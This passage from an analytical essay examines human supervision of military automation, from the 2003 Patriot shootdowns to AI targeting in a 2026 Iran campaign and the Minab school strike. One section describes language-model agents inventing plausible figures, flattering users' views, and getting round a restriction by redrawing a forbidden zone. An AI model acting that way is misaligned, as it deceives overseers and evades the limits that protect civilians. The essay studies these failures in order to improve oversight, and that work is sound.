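| Good plans discarded | About 49 | About 49 |
| Share of her rejections that were right | 27% | 16% |

Even the better supervisor is wrong in almost three of every four rejections. If her superiors judge her by that figure, they may discourage her from rejecting plans at all. But she discards only 2.7 good plans for each bad one she stops, which is worthwhile if a bad plan can kill someone and the planner can offer another good plan in seconds. The less careful supervisor discards 5.4 good plans for each bad one.

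The bad plans she lets through are, on average, harder to spot than the ones she stops. Suppose 15 of the 30 have obvious faults, such as a drone in two places at once, and 15 look sensible. She might stop 14 of the obvious ones and four of the others. Of the 12 bad plans that reach the drones, 11 would look sensible, compared with half of the original 30.

If programmers eliminate the obvious faults, the planner makes 15 bad plans instead of 30. She stops the same four sensible-looking ones, and 11 get through. The software's error rate has halved, but only one fewer bad plan reaches the drones. Her catch rate has fallen from 60% to 27%, although she is checking as carefully as before.

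A second officer who also catches 60% would leave about five of the original 12 if his mistakes were independent of hers. But if he looks at the same screen and finds the same plans convincing, he would stop only the one with the obvious fault and leave 11. He would also discard about 46 more good plans. He would be more useful on the ship's bridge, where he could see the cloud.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

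During the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and launchers. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which puts the crew on the loop. Patriot crews in Iraq were there to intercept ballistic missiles, but could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

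John Hawley is an Army psychologist who has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and the computer can more easily mistake one object for another.

The first shootdown happened at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend from about 18,000 feet. The Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The Patriot crew, who were watching for ballistic missiles, saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile on their radar display, coming straight at them. Their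 equipment sent an electronic challenge, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but it received no answer. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

A Royal Air Force board of inquiry found eight contributory factors, several of which arose outside the control station. Programmers had based the computer's criteria on anti-radiation missiles worldwide, so the criteria were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The board thought the criteria should have matched the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the air traffic.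 The Army had also trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had given them little practice in recognising false alarms.

US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF equipment. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command's investigators found no negligence and that nobody was disciplined. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, but listed those rules among the causes. The board called the operators fully trained, while FlightGlobal describes them as newly trained.

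The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. But if the jet had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting could have killed them. People need some reason to doubt a machine before they overrule it. This crew saw a missile symbol, got no reply from the aircraft and had no direct link to the battalion's headquarters.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Hawley reports that they put the launchers on standby, so that a battery could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. The second shootdown happened under this arrangement.

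On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala, returning to their carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's findings. A Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which also labelled the jet's path a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was aimed at the battery itself. The matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that they were all watching one hostile missile. The centre ordered the launch of two missiles, and the jet's pilot died.

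Hawley gives a different account. Radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries told them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. He either didn't know or had forgotten that they were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile but found the jet.

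The accounts agree that the system reported a missile where there was none, but they differ on whether anyone decided to fire. In Central Command's version, several people checked the report and made the same mistake. In Hawley's, the safeguard failed because a single order both lifted it and fired the missile. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. The Washington Post reports that Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

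The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, eight of them successfully and the ninth probably so. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile, and American Patriots mistakenly engaged two of the aircraft. That is a tiny error rate, but the two aircraft made up 18% of the 11 American Patriot engagements because friendly flights so greatly outnumbered enemy missiles. The same imbalance makes false alarms outnumber raiders off the coast.

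People also made this kind of mistake without input from Patriot. In a third incident, the pilot of a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile system.

Some people already knew about the faults. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that tests had shown the system misclassified targets, but the information never reached operator training. The Defense Science Board found that the IFF system had performed poorly in many exercises and that nobody had properly fixed it.

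Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main risks of military AI come from how people use it and over-rely on it, not from the technology. The Patriot cases support this only in part. The crews trusted the system too much, but the criteria were also too broad and the radios were missing, and a more sceptical crew would still have had both problems.

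### Faults of language-model agents

Anyone who had read Patriot's criteria could have worked out roughly which aircraft were at risk. A language-model agent has no such criteria to read, and its mistakes can be hard to tell from good work. Kahn and colleagues observe that AI errors are now often plausible but false outputs, whereas older systems failed more obviously.

Models sometimes invent information to fill a gap. Horowitz and Kahn give the example of a citation that attributes a nonexistent article to a real author. In a military plan, the equivalent might be a fuel figure for drone B that is within the normal range but comes from no document. A conventional planner without the figure would stop and report an error. The organisers of DASH-3 observed no such inventions, but observers are most likely to miss an invented number when it is believable.

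Models also tend to agree with the person using them, partly because developers train them on people's ratings, and people often prefer answers that match their own views. If the officer asks whether the northern boat looks like a raider, the agent may list reasons why it does, and it may do the same for a fishing boat if she asks about that instead. She may then mistake her own opinion for a second one, much as the two Patriot batteries took each other's error for confirmation. Her staff can test for this by asking both questions in separate sessions.

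An agent can explain its plan, but the explanation is also generated text and may not describe how the model arrived at the plan. The model can write an equally fluent case for a good plan and for a bad one. An officer who reads the explanation before looking at the map may interpret the map to fit the explanation.

Updates can make an officer's experience with a planner obsolete. Suppose the officer has learned over a year that her planner fails in cloud, and a new version handles cloud well but misjudges strong wind. The new version may be more reliable on average, but she may check it less effectively because she is still watching for problems with cloud. Each update therefore requires new tests, and somebody has to check every test plan.

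Finally, an agent that can use tools may act outside its instructions, by taking a step nobody asked for or getting round a restriction that blocks its task. For example, if it is forbidden to send the armed drone into a zone around a fishing boat, it might redraw the zone. It could do this without any hostile purpose, because training that rewards finished tasks can also reward shortcuts. A supervisor who watches only the drones would see an ordinary flight and have no sign that the zone had changed.

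### Remedies and their evidence

Telling people how good a machine is affects what some of them do. West Point cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when researchers described an adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The public made almost no distinction, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Kahn and colleagues take this to mean that the cadets were better calibrated. But the advice was right or wrong at random whatever the description, so heeding the description did not help the cadets. If trained people respond to stated quality, a false statement will mislead them more than it misleads the untrained. A headquarters should therefore check a planner's confidence figures against its record before displaying them.

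The case for explanations is weaker. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the most effective designs encouraged people to question advice and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who knew little about AI. An explanation therefore helps most when it points to something the officer can check. For example, "Drone B searched the north from 14:00 to 14:40, cloud cover unknown" would prompt her to check the weather report, while "the north has been thoroughly searched" would not.

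Many people who study accidents support training on failures, but the experimental evidence for it is limited. After the incidents of 2003, the Defense Science Board recommended practice with confusing scenarios that contain surprises, as Hawley reports in his 2007 study. Webb and Hunt propose that, before a mission, teams learn where a robot is likely to fail. The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to Patriot training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. He blamed short courses and a personnel system that moved operators on before they became experts.

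A headquarters can test whether its training works by adding known bad plans to the officer's list, while blocking the drones from carrying them out. This would show whether she catches 60% of bad plans or 30%, though a precise estimate takes time. If she catches 12 of 20 planted plans, her true rate could still be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. The planted plans also have to look sensible, or the test will measure only her ability to spot obvious faults.

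The evidence is better for independent checks that a plan meets its constraints, since the agent that He and colleagues tested with such checks never broke a written rule. These checks aren't affected by fatigue or by how persuasive a plan sounds, but they share the planner's blind spots if both use the same data. The British inquiry thought that a wider view of the air traffic would have made the Tornado more likely to be recognised as friendly, which supports giving checks their own source of information.

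Another proposal is to hand control back to people when conditions exceed what the machine can be trusted to handle. Webb and Hunt suggest deciding in advance when this should happen, and having a human make choices such as whether to keep watching a building or help a civilian escape. Their framework is untested, and it relies on the machine to detect when conditions exceed its limits and on a person who can take over in time.

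Automatic limits don't depend on anyone noticing an error, so they can stop the plausible mistakes that people let through. A limit might stop the armed drone from approaching a fishing boat unless two sensors identify the boat the same way. But someone has to be able to lift a limit, and Hawley's account of the second shootdown shows how that can go wrong. Lifting a limit should never trigger the action by itself. An agent also shouldn't be able to change its own limits, so programmers have to enforce them outside the language model.

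Limits can also prevent the right action. After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get that permission. The Patriots did not fire again during the campaign, and no more ballistic missiles came for them to intercept.

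## Planners in service and the 2026 Iran campaign

In 2003, Patriot computers classified incoming objects. By the time the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American headquarters had software that searched a whole country for targets, matched weapons to them and drafted options for attack. NBC Palm Springs' *Pentagon Struggles with AI Limits as Iran War Intensifies* (2026) calls the war the most AI-intensive in history. The war also tests how people supervise such software under pressure, although the US government has published little about the results.

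Some of the best-known systems are in daily service and others are still experiments:

| System | What the software does | What a person approves | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System (US and NATO allies) | Labels objects in images, ranks weapons for a target, drafts courses of action | The label, the target, the weapon and the strike | Operational |
| Thunderforge (US) | Looks for weaknesses in war plans and builds simulations | Any plan that a command adopts | Exercise in 2025; promotional accounts describe use at two commands in 2026 |
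| Agent Network (US) | Scans intelligence and proposes options | Every targeting decision, according to the Pentagon | Launched in June 2026, with testing still to come |
| Ukrainian long-range drones | Navigate and identify targets, even without a radio link | The final groups of targets | Operational |
| British planning aids | Describe each interested party's view of an issue | Everything, because the aids only inform | Prototype, 2021 to 2024 |

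### Thunderforge and the 36% claim

In March 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, announced Thunderforge, a project for planning across whole theatres of war. Scale AI leads the project, with a language model from Microsoft and modelling from Anduril. Several language-model agents examine a plan in parallel, covering different parts of the force, and point out weaknesses that the human planners may have missed. beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, an extract from IEEE Spectrum, reports that US Indo-Pacific Command tried some of these functions in a tabletop exercise in June 2025. The project was then at an early stage.

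Dan Tadross of Scale AI said the design would move the operator from "in the loop", managing a single process, to "on the loop", judging the options the system generates. Staff are on the loop for the analysis, which the agents carry out by themselves, but they are still in the loop for the plan, because a commander must adopt it before any ship sails.

According to the same extract, a language model might write a convincing plan that sends a warship through Australia. A route checker would reject that plan, but it would not detect that an agent had left out a relevant report. Omissions made up most of the failures when researchers tested language models on staff documents.

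The best-known figure for Thunderforge comes from its vendor, Scale AI. Newsroom America's *Breaking Defense Highlights Agentic AI for Faster Military Mission Planning* (2026) relays a claim that planning teams finished mission analysis 36% faster in independent testing, with output at least as good as that of control groups. The item also promotes a Scale AI ebook. The company makes a similar claim on a sponsored page, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*. Neither names the research organisation that ran the test, gives the number of teams, or describes how their work was graded.

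The two versions also differ in scope. Newsroom America's covers mission analysis, one of the seven steps in a NATO staff's planning, while Scale AI promises on its page to cut strategic and operational planning time by 36%. If mission analysis takes a quarter of the staff's planning time, cutting it by 36% shortens the whole process by only 9%.

The smaller claim is plausible, because mission analysis involves a lot of reading, which language models do quickly. But a team can also finish sooner by checking less, so the grading of its work matters more than the exact time saved. Newsroom America also relays a claim that agents can build a simulation scenario in hours instead of weeks. If true, this may be more important, because a staff could then wargame plans it would otherwise have had no time to test.

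### Maven and the agents around it

All US combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in each region, use the Maven Smart System, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Its main contractor is the data company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* estimates that the system has roughly 80,000 users, extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

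Maven puts drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around each possible target. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a target, compares the time, distance and fuel for each aircraft or missile that could strike it, picks one and orders the strike. The user is in the loop because they take each of these steps, but the software has already selected which objects to box and ranked the weapons.

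CSIS cites an assessment that about 20 soldiers using Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. The comparison doesn't include an error rate for either group. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from a 2024 report in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. CSIS says Maven has improved a lot since then, but its analysis gives no newer accuracy figures.

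Language models were added to the system later. They answer questions in plain English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. An official quoted in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* said they made targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. When the Iran war began, Maven's language model was Anthropic's Claude, although the Pentagon had fallen out with the company shortly before the first strikes.

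Agent Network goes further because its agents search without waiting for a question. According to the Department of War's release *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, they continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The department says that commanders stay in charge of every decision and that the software does not select or strike targets by itself.

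The release promises rigorous testing during development and fielding. The Pentagon set a July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of a group of projects that includes Agent Network. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that the Pentagon missed this deadline and made no statement about the projects' status. Pentagon strategy also requires adopting new frontier models within 30 days of their release. An agent may behave differently with each new model, so testers would have a month at most to find any new faults.

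Supervising many agents is harder than supervising one planner. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, an intelligence security official who doesn't work on Agent Network said that Pentagon offices are eagerly building their own agents and that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge. If an option passes through five agents before reaching a commander and contains an error, a tester must find which agent introduced it before anyone can fix it.

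Other countries' systems are harder to assess. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, says Israel is the most prominent other country to have used AI to identify strike targets. NATO allies use Maven. The drones Ukraine used to attack Russian airfields in June 2025 could identify targets without a radio link, but Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone maker, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. The only published results for China's IFPV, which plans missions for bombers and fighters, come from simulations.

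### The first day in Iran

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system existed. Kane and Chaudhry, using Pentagon data, give a total of 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Foreign Policy In Focus gives 13,500 and reports that Maven supported almost all of them. "Supported" could mean that the software proposed the target, or only that an officer looked at it on Maven's map.

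Accounts of Claude's role differ. Kane and Chaudhry write that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise the roughly 1,000 targets. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Both accounts could describe the same work, because a ranked list of points of interest becomes a list of targets once officers approve it. How much the officers changed the list is not public.

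Maven also helped plan the strikes. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference in March that it identified the unit best placed to hit each target and generated courses of action for that unit, including the direction of attack and the munitions (Arms Control Association, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). COA-GPT had done something similar in a video game two years earlier.

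A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds, but that interval does not measure how long anyone spent reviewing each target. Twenty teams working in parallel around the clock would have had about 29 minutes per target, or nearly an hour if they did all their reviewing in the two days before the first strike. Staff may also have examined some sites years earlier. The average review time cannot be calculated because the number of teams is not public.

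Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a video quoted by Newswav that humans would always make the final decisions on "what to shoot and what not to shoot". He added that AI could turn processes that used to take hours, and sometimes days, into seconds.

That saving doesn't have to reduce scrutiny. Drew Cukor, who founded Project Maven, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. On those figures, a three-hour job contained a little over five minutes of analysis, so software that did all the collecting could cut the job to about that length without reducing the analysis. However, an analyst who collects the data by hand may notice something odd in it, such as a football pitch inside a naval base.

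Most public information about the actual review comes from a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation, which cites officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon inquiry. Erfan (2026) summarises the investigation in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, written for a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration. By this account, staff had far less time to finalise targets than in past conflicts, and Maven helped cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes.

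The Pentagon had also cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. In a twelve-hour shift, ten people could have spent about seven minutes on each of 1,000 targets, compared with 43 seconds for one person.

The pace could rise further. Kane and Chaudhry cite a figure of 5,000 targets in a single day from Manson's book. At that rate, each of the 20 teams would have less than six minutes per target.

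### The school in Minab

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab at around 10:45 on the first morning. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults. An official told Michigan Public (2026) that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault, and the military opened a formal investigation.

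The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound, and US databases still listed the site as military. But by 2017, the school appears to have had its own entrances and walls separating it from the neighbouring base. A 2018 satellite image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

An analyst noticed the changes in 2019. According to Erfan's summary of the Bloomberg report, the analyst logged them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, so the correction never reached the people who needed it. The Decoder gives a similar account, based on reporting by the Los Angeles Times.

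The Defense Intelligence Agency had historically paid more attention to Iran's missiles, and to China and North Korea, than to Iran's navy, according to The New York Times. President Trump then made Iran's navy a top priority of the war. Commanders therefore needed many naval targets quickly, and the records for naval sites had probably been maintained less than those for other sites.

Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence about potential targets was severely out of date, then approved strikes including the one that hit the school. Two of Cohen's sources said the reason was "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war. The warnings were built into the platform that staff use to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored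 intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

There is less evidence about Maven. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers missed.

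These accounts may concern different kinds of warning, which would explain why commanders bypassed warnings in one and staff waited for a warning that never came in the other. An alert that a record is old could appear on hundreds of targets, and commanders in a hurry might dismiss them all. An alert that a particular building looks like a school would be much harder to dismiss. The new function might provide the second kind, as long as it can read the system that held the analyst's note.

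On the public evidence, the fault lay first in the data and then in the human review. The officials cited by Bloomberg also listed overreliance on AI among the causes, but they described people expecting the software to make a check that it did not perform. Nothing public shows that Claude or any other model picked the school, misread an image of it or moved it up a list. Just Security notes that nobody has publicly attributed the strike to an AI error, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* had already reported that sources blamed people.

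The headline of Erfan's article makes a stronger claim than its text. So does the headline of a French summary, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, which presents Palantir's AI as the origin of the strike.

In an earlier case, the US military confirmed that it had used AI. Airwars reports that an American official told Bloomberg the military had used computer vision to find possible threats for a set of strikes, and that the Pentagon later admitted the strikes had killed one civilian. Airwars identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The Pentagon's admission does not establish that the software made the mistake.

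AI could still have contributed to the deaths in Minab by speeding up targeting. A staff using the same database without Maven might also have struck the school. But at 100 targets a day, commanders would have had less reason to skip the warnings, and the strike might have come days later, leaving time for someone to look at a recent image.

Speed also affects how many mistakes a force makes before it learns of the first. The first two stages of the Minab damage assessment took up to a week and indicated that the United States was responsible. If one target record in 1,000 had an error like the one in Minab, a force striking 1,000 targets a day would make about seven such mistakes in a week, while a force striking 100 a day would probably make one or none.

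The US military has been slow to learn from the mistake. Cohen reports that Central Command shared what investigators learned in interviews with only a handful of officers, although the information could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. The command received the investigators' findings in April. As of early July, nobody had ordered the usual third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. One US official told Cohen that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that stage, and that the failures went back years and needed more examination.

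In July, Associated Press (2026) reported that more than 120 days had passed without a final accounting. The report was still unreleased in September. The public therefore doesn't know how long anyone looked at the target, which alerts were on the screen, or whether software had ranked the site. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asking what part AI plays in selecting targets.

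### The September hearing

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. Oliverio (2026) reported the hearing for Military Times in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

The Pentagon had stated its position on this criticism before the hearing. In the spring, Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." According to NBC Palm Springs, he added that AI was not making lethal decisions.

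Hegseth and the witnesses could both be right, because he was describing who makes the decision and they were asking how much that decision achieves. Senior commanders approved the strike on the school, so humans did decide, but they relied on a record that had been wrong for years, and their approval did not correct it.

Minab only partly supports the witnesses, though. The commanders had the authority to remove the site from the list. They didn't know it was a school, but they had a warning that their information was old. A building can't move, so waiting a day for a new image would probably have done little harm. They had a good deal of control and chose not to use it, which is a different failure from being unable to keep up with a machine.

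The witnesses' argument is stronger for a tool like Agent Network. When a target is mobile and the software offers a new option within seconds, a commander who stops to check may lose the chance to strike. The commander therefore has more to lose by checking when the evidence is newest and nobody else has reviewed it.

Foreign Policy In Focus asks why a system that speeds up targeting has no equally clear public requirement to slow down after grave civilian harm. A narrower rule could apply before harm occurs. For example, the software could hold every fixed target that has an age warning until someone has looked at a recent image. Commanders could still override the hold, but only one target at a time.

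### Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon is preparing to buy and operate many more unmanned systems. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced that he wanted an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would bring together the armed forces' scattered work on drones. As of early December, the command is still only a plan.

*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the schedule in a memo of 30 November. The Pentagon is to consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of the year and send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The command should reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. A new command of this type needs authority from Congress, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass legislation.

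The approved mission is to rapidly build and sustain affordable unmanned forces and to win the "cost exchange", which means destroying things that cost the enemy more than the drones cost to use. It does not specify how many drones one person will supervise or which of the drones' decisions will need approval.

Under the memo, the project's leaders were to give the services directions on career fields for robotics by 4 December. This could affect the quality of supervision, because a drone supervisor with a career in robotics, unlike the Patriot operators Hawley described, could stay in the same work long enough to learn how the software fails.

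## Who answers for a plan

Suppose the planner marks a boat as a suspected raider and recommends a warning shot. The officer ashore gives the order, and drone C's shot kills a man on deck, who turns out to be a fisherman. A US Defense Department official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* placed responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool with the human operator and the chain of command, not with the software.

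Nobody seriously proposes to court-martial a program. Holding the officer responsible takes more argument, which usually runs as follows:

- She knew enough about the boat and the planner to judge the recommendation.
- She could have refused it.
- She had a fair chance to notice what was wrong with it.
- She approved it anyway, so she is responsible for the death.

### "A person approved it"

She knew she was ordering a shot that could kill. She didn't know that the programmers had set the red mark to appear at a 10% probability of a threat, and she took it for a near certainty. She is therefore responsible for accepting some risk, but it is harder to hold her responsible for accepting a 90% chance that the boat was harmless. If her training had covered the threshold and she had forgotten it, she would have a much weaker excuse.

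She could also have refused, at least on paper. But if she overrules the planner and the boat is a raider, the crew may die and the log will record that she ignored a correct warning. If she approves and the planner is wrong, she can point to its recommendation. An officer concerned about her career may find approval safer. This doesn't excuse her, since soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders even under much greater pressure, but it makes the people who set those incentives partly responsible.

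Evidence can help show whether she had a fair chance to notice the fault. A headquarters that adds known bad plans to its officers' lists can measure how many they catch. If trained officers catch 30% of the bad plans that look sensible, about 70% would probably have missed this one too, and her mistake alone is little evidence of carelessness. Her workload also matters, and somebody decided how large it would be. An officer who receives 90 changes an hour and needs 45 seconds to check each one can check only 80 of them, however careful she is.

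In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can leave nobody responsible. People normally blame a machine's maker or operator because one of them controls what it does. A learning machine can act on rules that neither of them wrote or could have predicted, so neither has enough control to deserve the blame.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007), asking who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. Its programmers may have warned that it would sometimes choose the wrong target. Its commander did not determine the choice, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow held that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

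The argument only partly applies to planners. If an optimiser sends drone B into cloud because its table has no entry for weather, the cause is clear, and investigators can find out who built the table. A language-model agent is closer to what Matthias described, because even its developers can't reliably predict its plans. But a person ordered the warning shot, whereas Sparrow worried about attacks that no person had ordered. Her approval closes the responsibility gap if she knew enough, could refuse and had a fair chance to notice the fault, but otherwise it only records that she approved the plan.

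In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure despite having had little control over it. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. In a responsibility gap, by contrast, nobody takes the blame. The second Patriot shootdown came close to producing both. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who had failed to stop a launch he may not have known he had triggered, but Central Command then disciplined nobody.

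### Why commanders answer for what they can't inspect

The usual reply is that commanders have never been able to inspect everything they answer for. A general can't read a lieutenant's mind or check the code in a missile. If a ship runs aground while its captain is asleep, the navy may still remove the captain from command.

The captain's case involves a mild form of accountability, though, since losing a command is not a criminal conviction. Even under the strict doctrine in the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a military commander's guilt depends on knowledge and opportunity. Commanders are guilty of crimes by forces under their control only if they failed to control those forces properly, knew or had reason to know of the crimes, and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

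Software also differs from a lieutenant. A lieutenant who unlawfully shoots a fisherman answers for it personally, and the commander is responsible as well. When a program makes the mistake, only the commander's responsibility remains. Commanders also train with their subordinates for years and can usually guess which of them will panic. Missiles are a better comparison. A commander trusts a missile because other people have tested it and described its limits, so the comparison justifies trusting a program only as far as its testing does.

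This moves some of the responsibility away from the moment of approval and towards earlier decisions. Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa, told Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) that the more autonomous a system is, the more its developers' decisions drive the outcome. For the dead fisherman, who answers depends on what went wrong:

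| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it | What the officer answers for |
|---|---|---|
| The display hid the probability behind a red mark | Whoever specified and accepted the display | Not asking what red meant, if her training had raised it |
| One person received 90 changes an hour | The headquarters that set her workload | Not reporting that she couldn't keep up |
| Nobody tested the latest version on fishing boats | The officials who approved the update | Very little, unless someone had warned her |
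| She saw nets on the deck and fired anyway | The officer | The death |

Several rows can apply at once. Sharing responsibility creates a risk that each person will blame the others. A headquarters can reduce this risk by recording, before the mission, who accepted the display, the workload and the tests.

### Judgement or control

American policy rests on Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. It requires the armed forces to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any use of force. The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, and a Defense Department official quoted on the department's Manufacturing Technology website called the revision "a clarification, not a major change". Among other things, it clarified which weapons need an extra review by senior officials before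 formal development and again before fielding.

The directive doesn't ban any particular weapon, as Michael Horowitz told reporters when he was the Pentagon official responsible for this policy. It also doesn't cover early science and technology work, Breaking Defense reports.

ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) objects that the directive does not define the "appropriate" level of human judgement, and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress. American diplomats defended the vagueness in a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, arguing that no single level of judgement suits every weapon and situation. They have a point, because a rule strict enough for drone C would stop a ship from shooting down a missile in time. But if the standard changes from case to case, an investigator has little to judge a particular case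 against.

The judgement requirement is also mainly about design. A weapon can meet it by allowing an officer to exercise judgement, even if she is too busy to do so. A separate clause requires people who authorise or operate such weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war.

Many governments and campaigners prefer another standard, "meaningful human control". The phrase spread through the debate on autonomous weapons from 2013, at first without an agreed meaning. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a philosophical definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), with two conditions:

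- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** its actions can be traced to at least one person in its design or use who understands what it can do and recognises his or her own responsibility for it.

Neither condition requires anyone to press a button. If the link fails and a drone follows the crew because the officer's purpose was to keep them alive, the system meets the tracking condition even though no one is supervising it. The planner that stayed beside the empty ship did not meet the condition, although the officer had a working link and could have overruled the planner.

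The red mark shows where the standards differ. Drone C passes the directive fairly easily, because an officer decides whether it fires. Tracing is harder to satisfy, because the officer knew about this boat but not about the 10% threshold, and the programmer who understood the threshold knew nothing about the boat. If nobody understood how the threshold applied to the boat, her order was not under meaningful human control, although she was formally in the loop.

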